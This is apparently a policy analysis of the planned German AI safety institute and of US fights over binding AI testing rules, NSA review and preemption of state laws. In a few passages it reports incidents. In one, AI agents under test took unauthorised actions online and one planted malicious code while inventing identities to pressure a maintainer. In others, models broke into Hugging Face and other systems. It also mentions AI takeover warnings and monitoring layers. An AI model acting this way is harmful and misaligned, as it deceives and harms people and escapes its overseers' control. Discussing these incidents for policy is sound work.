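The campaigners succeeded most clearly on the institute's powers. Kira, Bitkom and the government all wanted it to advise, not regulate. However, interest groups had also asked for a clear separation from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency so that developers would trust the institute, and the government chose those two agencies as the institute's core.

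The budget demands are less precise than they look. Fox and Leicht took their €60 million from what they understood Britain would spend in the coming years, and Bitkom put UK AISI's budget at more than €76 million a year. Both asked Germany to match Britain, but neither worked out what a German institute would need. It might need more money to catch up, or less if it can use Britain's free testing software.

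Bitkom attached an unusual condition to its request that the government release the money in stages, and only as the institute hired outstanding experts. This would stop a weak institute from spending €75 million a year on ordinary staff. But outstanding experts will hesitate to join a body whose funding depends on their joining, so the government would have to guarantee the first salaries. Bitkom wanted to start with a technical director of international reputation, who would then recruit a founding team, but the government began with staff it already had.

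### Why industry wanted a narrow remit

Bitkom wanted the institute to study cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It asked the government to leave out labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. Reacting to the June decision, Bitkom (2026) said other bodies already handled those questions competently.

Germany has authorities for data protection and consumer affairs, but none of them can test a frontier model. An institute that repeated their work would have less time for testing, which nobody else was doing. Bitkom also argued that a focused institute would find it easier to resist political pressure and keep its technical reputation. It applied the same argument to industry's interests, and wanted other parts of government to handle competitiveness and building data centres. This restraint is more notable because the US institute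 has taken on promoting American industry.

Bitkom's members had a further reason to prefer a narrow remit, though the association did not mention it. Some 82 percent of them have their headquarters in Germany, where few companies build frontier models. A narrow institute would mainly examine products from the United States and China. A broad one would also study recruitment software, medical systems and customer data, which many German companies sell or use. These studies would carry no penalties themselves, but authorities that can punish companies could use them as evidence. Bitkom had already asked for a delay to the EU's rules on high-risk AI, which cover several of the same uses.

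The researchers' concept has the opposite strengths. Germans are more likely to encounter AI in a job application or a hospital than in an attack on a power station, and a public institute could discover failures that neither the maker nor the user has a reason to report. But specialists who can assess discrimination in hiring can rarely also test a model on virology. An institute with €60 million a year might afford both groups, but one with only a few borrowed officials cannot.

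Both sides have so far got some of what they wanted. The council's decision focused on cybersecurity, which suited Bitkom. The government then said the institute would also assess the opportunities of AI, share its security findings with business and civil society, and cover more subjects in the second phase. dpa-AFX's examples of the car and the tumour are also closer to what the researchers wanted than to Bitkom's list.

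Even with a narrow remit, the institute would face difficult choices about which models to cover. Pralle and colleagues argue that it should not limit itself to the large general-purpose models covered by the AI Act, because specialised models trained on genetic data could also help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. They acknowledge that defining frontier AI too broadly would stretch the institute's attention.

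### Why the legal form matters

German campaigners wanted a law largely so that the institute could pay its staff properly, whereas campaigners in Washington and London wanted one mainly to protect an institute or to give somebody power over companies.

Federally funded bodies in Germany may not normally pay their employees more than comparable federal staff earn, while frontier AI developers can offer far more. Kira and Bitkom therefore recommended a limited company (GmbH) owned entirely by the government, like SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. Public-sector wage agreements do not bind such a company in the same way as an authority, but the ban on better pay still applies if it is federally funded, so a GmbH alone would not be enough. In 2023 parliament passed a special law for SPRIND that lets it decide for itself whether there are compelling reasons to pay more.

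The same law lets SPRIND carry over up to 30 percent of its yearly budget, whereas government money usually has to be spent within the year. With the €75 million that Bitkom proposed, the institute could keep up to €22.5 million for the following year, which would help if a new model required expensive tests in January.

Bitkom suggested that the cabinet quickly found the company by its own decision, and that parliament then pass a law with the pay exemption and a route to classified information. The law would also give the institute some basis in law, and a stronger one if it set out the institute's duties.

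Setting up the institute as a company would not guarantee its independence. As sole shareholder, the government would appoint the director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues, who favour a GmbH, present this as democratic accountability, but a future minister could also use these powers to stop an inconvenient report. Wählisch instead asks for stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish, citing the US institute's change of mission in 2025. A law could add these safeguards to either a company or a public authority.

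The institute also may not need to be a company. UK AISI pays better than the rest of the civil service but is still part of a ministry. German public law is less flexible, and Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could get comparable exemptions.

### The regional bids

While the associations argued about what the institute should do, politicians competed to have it in their regions. Germany has long spread its federal institutions around the country, and a new one brings well-paid jobs and prestige.

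Saarland, a small state on the French border, campaigned hardest to host the institute. In August 2026 Stephan Toscani, who leads the Christian Democrats in the state parliament, called it "the ideal location". His party is in opposition there but holds the chancellorship and the federal digital ministry. The state's Social Democratic leader, Anke Rehlinger, also supported the bid and offered money, including temporary help with the rent. Several local research institutions wrote a letter backing it.

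The case for Saarbrücken rested on what the city already had: a university, DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck institutes, and branch offices of the two agencies that form the institute's core. Five of the seven researchers who wrote the concept worked for DFKI or CISPA, which would gain from having the institute nearby. But the concept was published months before the contest over the site, so there is no reason to think they wrote it to benefit Saarland.

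Bavaria campaigned for Munich, which has a large technology industry. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt, whose ministry shares responsibility for the institute, belongs to Bavaria's governing party. Individual members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Little of this contest appears in the lobby register, which exempts state governments and politicians acting in office.

The government chose Berlin for the first phase. The Chancellery and the digital and interior ministries took part in the decision and reportedly wanted the institute close to the federal government. This makes sense for a body that will brief several ministries at short notice, sometimes with classified material. Germany moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons. An institute in the capital may also find it easier to attract foreign experts.

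Saarland's economy minister said the state would try again in the second phase, and that he would have preferred a single decision about the whole institute, based strictly on the merits. Splitting the institute between advisers in Berlin and a laboratory in Saarbrücken might satisfy both sides, but it would separate the people who test models from the people who explain the results to ministers.

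### What remains undecided

The government told parliament in July 2026 that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure, and in October it still had no concrete plans for staff or funding. Kira and Bitkom are pressing for a company with British levels of funding. Bitkom and the DFKI researchers will probably keep disagreeing about the remit, since the government has promised a broader second phase without saying what that phase will add.

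Wählisch, a specialist in international relations at the University of Birmingham, argues that the institute's own testing also needs strict controls. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The testers had given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. They discovered the problem themselves, published it and set out to change their methods. A German institute modelled on UK AISI would have to adopt the new methods too, including continuous monitoring and limits on what an agent can access.

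The government also has to decide what happens when testers find something serious. Wählisch wants the government to settle in advance which authority can demand changes from a developer, when the institute must involve other agencies and when it must tell the public. Otherwise, he warns, good research could lead to no action.

The two agencies in the institute's core could give the government a way to act on a warning about a particular model, which may worry developers. The Federal Network Agency can ask the European Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act. A company that voluntarily showed DE-AISI an unreleased model might therefore find that its information had led to a formal case against it. Pralle and colleagues recommend keeping developers' information from the two agencies. This would protect DE-AISI's access to models, but the government would then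 need another way to act on such a warning.

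## Where the coalition divides: binding rules and state laws

The American groups that asked Congress for a permanent institute in 2024 avoided saying in their letters whether developers should have to let outsiders test their models, or whether states may keep their own AI laws. Congress and the White House took up both questions in 2026, and the former partners disagreed with one another.

### A letter no company signed

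On 16 September 2026 ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the US Senate setting out what they called the minimum for a federal AI law. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards for advanced AI. Independent auditors would examine the most advanced models and how companies develop them, whether or not the companies agreed. The organisations also asked Congress to let states go further than the federal rules.

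The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and Public Knowledge all signed. They or their sister groups had also signed letters supporting the institute in 2024. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed too, as did Public Citizen, which had signed only the first of the earlier letters. No company or trade association signed, although they had dominated the October 2024 list.

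The signatories did not mention the institute or say which agency should write the standards. ARI was still interested in the institute and had asked Congress in April to give the institute more money. But the institute can test a model only when the developer agrees, so it could not meet the September demands. Congress would have to give new powers to the institute or to another body.

The signatories also did not say who should choose and pay the auditors. The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the law requires the audit. A publicly funded institute could check the auditors' work, so mandatory audits would not make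 it redundant.

### The voluntary alternative

President Trump took the opposite approach in his order of 2 June 2026. He told agencies to design a framework in which developers could give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences, permits or clearance before release.

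The White House went further in this direction less than two weeks after the September letter. On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page accord with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors or evaluators check it again, and a committee of the company's board reads the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would have to police themselves.

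The companies accepted outside audits, one of the letter's main demands, but the accord has no penalties for skipping them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with the June order, which at least gave the government a role in examining models.

There is a reasonable case for keeping tests voluntary. The companies could start on the accord at once, whereas Congress has yet to pass a law. The accord also covers training, which a test before release may miss. And because methods for testing AI agents are still unsettled, a law that prescribed particular tests could force companies to keep using poor ones. But these arguments don't address the signatories' main objection, which was that a company could break its promise. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

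In practice the American system is less voluntary than the order and the accord suggest. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June without needing a law on AI testing. The government already has power over developers' releases, but no law specifies what developers must do to avoid its use. A company might reasonably prefer a compulsory review with a deadline.

### What the summer's incidents changed

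Before the summer of 2026, advocates of binding rules relied mostly on predictions about loss of control. After OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, and Anthropic's models got into companies' systems during tests, advocates could cite intrusions that the developers had confirmed.

Researchers disputed descriptions of the model that attacked Hugging Face as "rogue", saying it had been pursuing a goal set by humans, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, which draws partly on Associated Press reporting. This matters for the kind of rule Congress might write. If the model was pursuing its assigned goal by a method nobody intended, the company had failed to contain and monitor it. An auditor could check a company's containment, but a tester who receives only the finished model cannot.

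The incidents therefore weakened the case for relying on tests run just before release, whether voluntary or compulsory. The September signatories asked for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", and complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. The institute could do some of this work if developers gave it access earlier, but H.R. 9363, Obernolte's separate bill on the institute, would not require them to.

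Company leaders changed their public positions too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. He cited the Hugging Face attack and warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would provide desks, badges and laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment. These evaluators would see much more than pre-release testers do, but companies would be granting the access voluntarily.

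Congress responded quickly but has not yet passed a law in response. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thought that the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and that Congress could move quickly on them (reported by Saxena). If he is right, the remaining disagreement is mostly about who enforces the rules and what happens to state laws.

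The midterm elections added pressure too, but its meaning is less clear. In one exit poll reported by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about local power and water supplies rather than models that escape control.

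### What would the NSA leave for the institute?

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, responded to the incidents with a bill that would make testing compulsory but assign it to an intelligence agency. He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before first releasing them, and again after substantial changes. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans.

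The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review once by 30 days. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reports, the developer could release the model. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed reviewer didn't finish in time.

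The institute would probably lose much of its most important work. Under H.R. 9363, it would test models for nearly the same dangers as the compulsory review, but only if developers volunteered. A developer that had just spent up to 60 days under compulsory review would have little reason to volunteer for similar tests at another agency.

Some useful work would remain for the institute. The Commerce Department, which houses it, would write the regulations together with the Defense Department and the NSA. The institute's scientists could help decide which models the law should cover and how to test them. They could also study dangers outside the NSA's list, such as models that deceive their operators or evade control. That would be a real division of labour only if it were written into the law or the regulations. The June order had already given security agencies work that the institute was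 doing.

The NSA holds classified knowledge of attacks and foreign weapons programmes that few civilian scientists can match. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But the September signatories had asked for "transparent" as well as mandatory evaluations, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish much. The bill would compel companies to cooperate, but the public might learn nothing about the models it uses.

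### How the June draft tied the institute to state laws

Gottheimer had also helped lead the Democratic opposition to the Great American AI Act that summer. The dispute was mainly about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

Earlier preemption attempts had offered opponents little in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to attach preemption to the defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

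Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have given the institute a legal basis, the prospect of more money and a role supervising compulsory audits. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. Both the restriction on states and the audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives left states free to regulate the use of AI and to enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. But it defined "development" to include a company's decision, before release, on whether a model meets safety thresholds, so a state could not have required a safety test before a model went on sale. The preemption also covered the development of "any artificial intelligence model", while the new federal audits applied only to the largest frontier developers. States would have lost power over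 how smaller companies build hiring or medical models, with no federal audit to replace it.

Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. States would have kept some influence, because their attorneys general could have chosen to receive the audit reports and sue developers that broke the audit rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day.

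The timing of the exchange favoured industry. The section on state laws contains no delay, so it would apparently have taken effect as soon as the president signed the act. But the commerce secretary would have had 60 days to establish the institute and another three months to appoint the director, who then had to write rules for the audits. Even if the secretary met both deadlines, states could have gone five months without their laws before a director was in place to write the federal replacement.

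Funding would have been a bigger risk. Preempting state laws requires no budget, but the institute would have depended largely on appropriations, with fees covering only some of its costs. States could therefore have given up their laws in return for an institute too small to replace them.

### Why the deal failed

The conveners of the 2024 coalition ended up on opposite sides. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists ITI and BSA among the draft's supporters. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts the week of the draft's release, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

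Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Gottheimer, who lead House Democrats' commission on AI, rejected the draft the day it came out, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive talks. The civil-liberties group ACLU and the trade union federation AFL-CIO also opposed the preemption. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but would not accept restricting what states can do, as MeriTalk reported.

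The commission's statement doesn't show how many Democrats agreed. Three Democrats had released the draft with three Republicans, and Lieu later said the commission spoke only for itself. The draft also lacked firm Republican backing. In Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), House majority leader Steve Scalise says he supports preemption but plans to look to the energy and commerce committee, rather than Obernolte, for AI legislation.

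The sponsors then split the draft and moved the institute into H.R. 9363, which separated it from the dispute over state laws. Foushee, who had just rejected the full draft, amended the smaller bill in committee three weeks later, and nobody on the committee voted against it. The opponents had evidently objected more to the draft's treatment of state laws than to the institute.

Because of the split, supporters of preemption could no longer use a popular institute to help pass an unpopular clause. They had to offer something else, and in July's FRONTIER Act they offered safety rules for frontier developers.

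### The case for one federal rule

In January 2026, before the draft appeared, a group of organisations asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. The free-market think tank R Street published their letter as *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signatories argued that AI systems operate across state borders, so a few large states could set the rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there. They also argued that companies would pass the cost of complying with different state laws on to customers, and that start-ups would suffer most because they cannot afford large legal departments.

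The argument about borders is strongest for frontier models. A company normally trains such a model once and sells it everywhere, so California cannot regulate its training without affecting Texas. The risks are national too, and a federal tester can use secret information that no state has. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

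The argument about start-ups is less convincing for laws on frontier models, since very few start-ups can afford to train one. It is more convincing for laws such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan also listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would displace.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade association, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumed would follow. CCIA's count of state laws is more useful. Legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, so companies face far fewer laws than the number of bills suggests, though still enough to create a lot of legal work.

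R Street's co-signatories also differed from Obernolte and Trahan on timing. They asked Congress to suspend state laws first, to create "space" for a national framework later. Companies freed from state laws would then have had less reason to help Congress agree on federal ones. The June draft was a better offer to safety groups because it contained both the suspension and the framework.

### The case for keeping state laws

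ARI's Brad Carson objected that the draft would turn existing state protections into a "federal ceiling". He argued that states had protected families for two decades while Congress failed to act on technology. The history of the draft supports him. Hendrix cites lawyers at DLA Piper who found that the draft's rules for frontier developers appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress had passed the ten-year ban in 2025, the drafters might have had far fewer state laws to draw on.

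States can also react faster. Fiefia said at a debate on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Models became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, and a state that discovered a new danger in the first month of a three-year freeze would have had to wait for Congress to act or for the freeze to end.

Some opponents of preemption accept that companies need consistent rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could resolve direct conflicts under ordinary legal principles. Companies would get much of the consistency they want, but at the highest standard. This approach would work only if Congress kept the federal rules up to date.

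The FRONTIER Act has been moving towards this position. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the bill would keep state laws on AI users, the protection of minors and states' own purchases. In her November revision, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override only weaker state laws and is close to what the September signatories had asked for. The revision came about two weeks after her party won both chambers. That victory probably mattered more than the summer's incidents, since the original clause was introduced two days after the Hugging Face disclosure.

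A federal floor is hard to apply because someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. A state might require audits twice as often as the federal law but accept less qualified auditors. Courts would probably have to settle such cases one by one, and companies would need to comply with both laws in the meantime. Industry could fairly complain that it had accepted federal rules without getting the single standard it wanted.

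### Do companies support the institute to avoid regulation?

Critics can plausibly argue that the companies in the 2024 coalition benefit from an institute that cannot block a model. The industry can say that the government is already dealing with safety, which may persuade legislators that they don't need to do more. The July 2024 letter's emphasis on voluntary standards suited the companies well.

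If the charge were true, companies would be expected to support a small institute and oppose every binding rule. Their records are more mixed.

| Organisation | Support for the institute | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed three letters in 2024; asked for more resources and duties for it in 2026 | Called for mandatory national requirements in September 2026; signed the voluntary accord the same month |
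| Anthropic | Signed in October 2024 | Called for a slowdown and embedded evaluators; signed the accord |
| Google | Signed in October 2024 | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Signed in July and October 2024 | Signed the accord |
| ITI and BSA | Helped lead the 2024 letters; ITI asked for a law and more money in June 2026 | Supported the June draft, which combined compulsory audits with preemption |

The charge fits OpenAI least well, because a company that wanted a harmless tester would not ask for a stronger one and for mandatory requirements as well. However, OpenAI risked little by publicly calling for those requirements, since no bill containing them was close to passing, and it also signed an accord with no penalties. Anthropic has made a concession by accepting outside evaluators in its offices, although it can set the terms of their access. There is less evidence about Google and Meta,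 which supported the institute and a voluntary accord. Their support is consistent with the charge, but they may also have preferred a familiar arrangement.

The trade associations ITI and BSA provide the most informative evidence because they took a position on an actual draft. They supported it even though it would have subjected large developers to compulsory audits and fines of up to $1 million a day, which contradicts the idea that industry will accept an institute only as a substitute for rules. But the draft would also have removed state laws on AI development, and their support may have depended on that.

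CCIA's priorities suggest the same. In May 2026 it unsuccessfully asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, and it was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in July praising the FRONTIER Act. Its president, Matt Schruers, says preemption is not an end in itself and that companies want a "harmonized national approach", though that approach could still be weak.

The evidence better supports a narrower charge, that many companies will accept some federal regulation if it protects them from stricter or more varied state laws. The institute is useful to them because a respected federal tester makes it easier to argue that states can leave regulation to the federal government. Safety groups also helped create an institute without enforcement powers. ARI, for example, accepted this limit in 2024, presumably as a first step.

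Trahan's revision would keep federal obligations on frontier developers but let stronger state laws survive. The response to it will be a better test of the companies' position than anything they have said so far. If ITI and BSA support it, that will show they are willing to accept regulation without getting preemption in return. If they oppose it while continuing to lobby for H.R. 9363, the critics will have a much stronger case.
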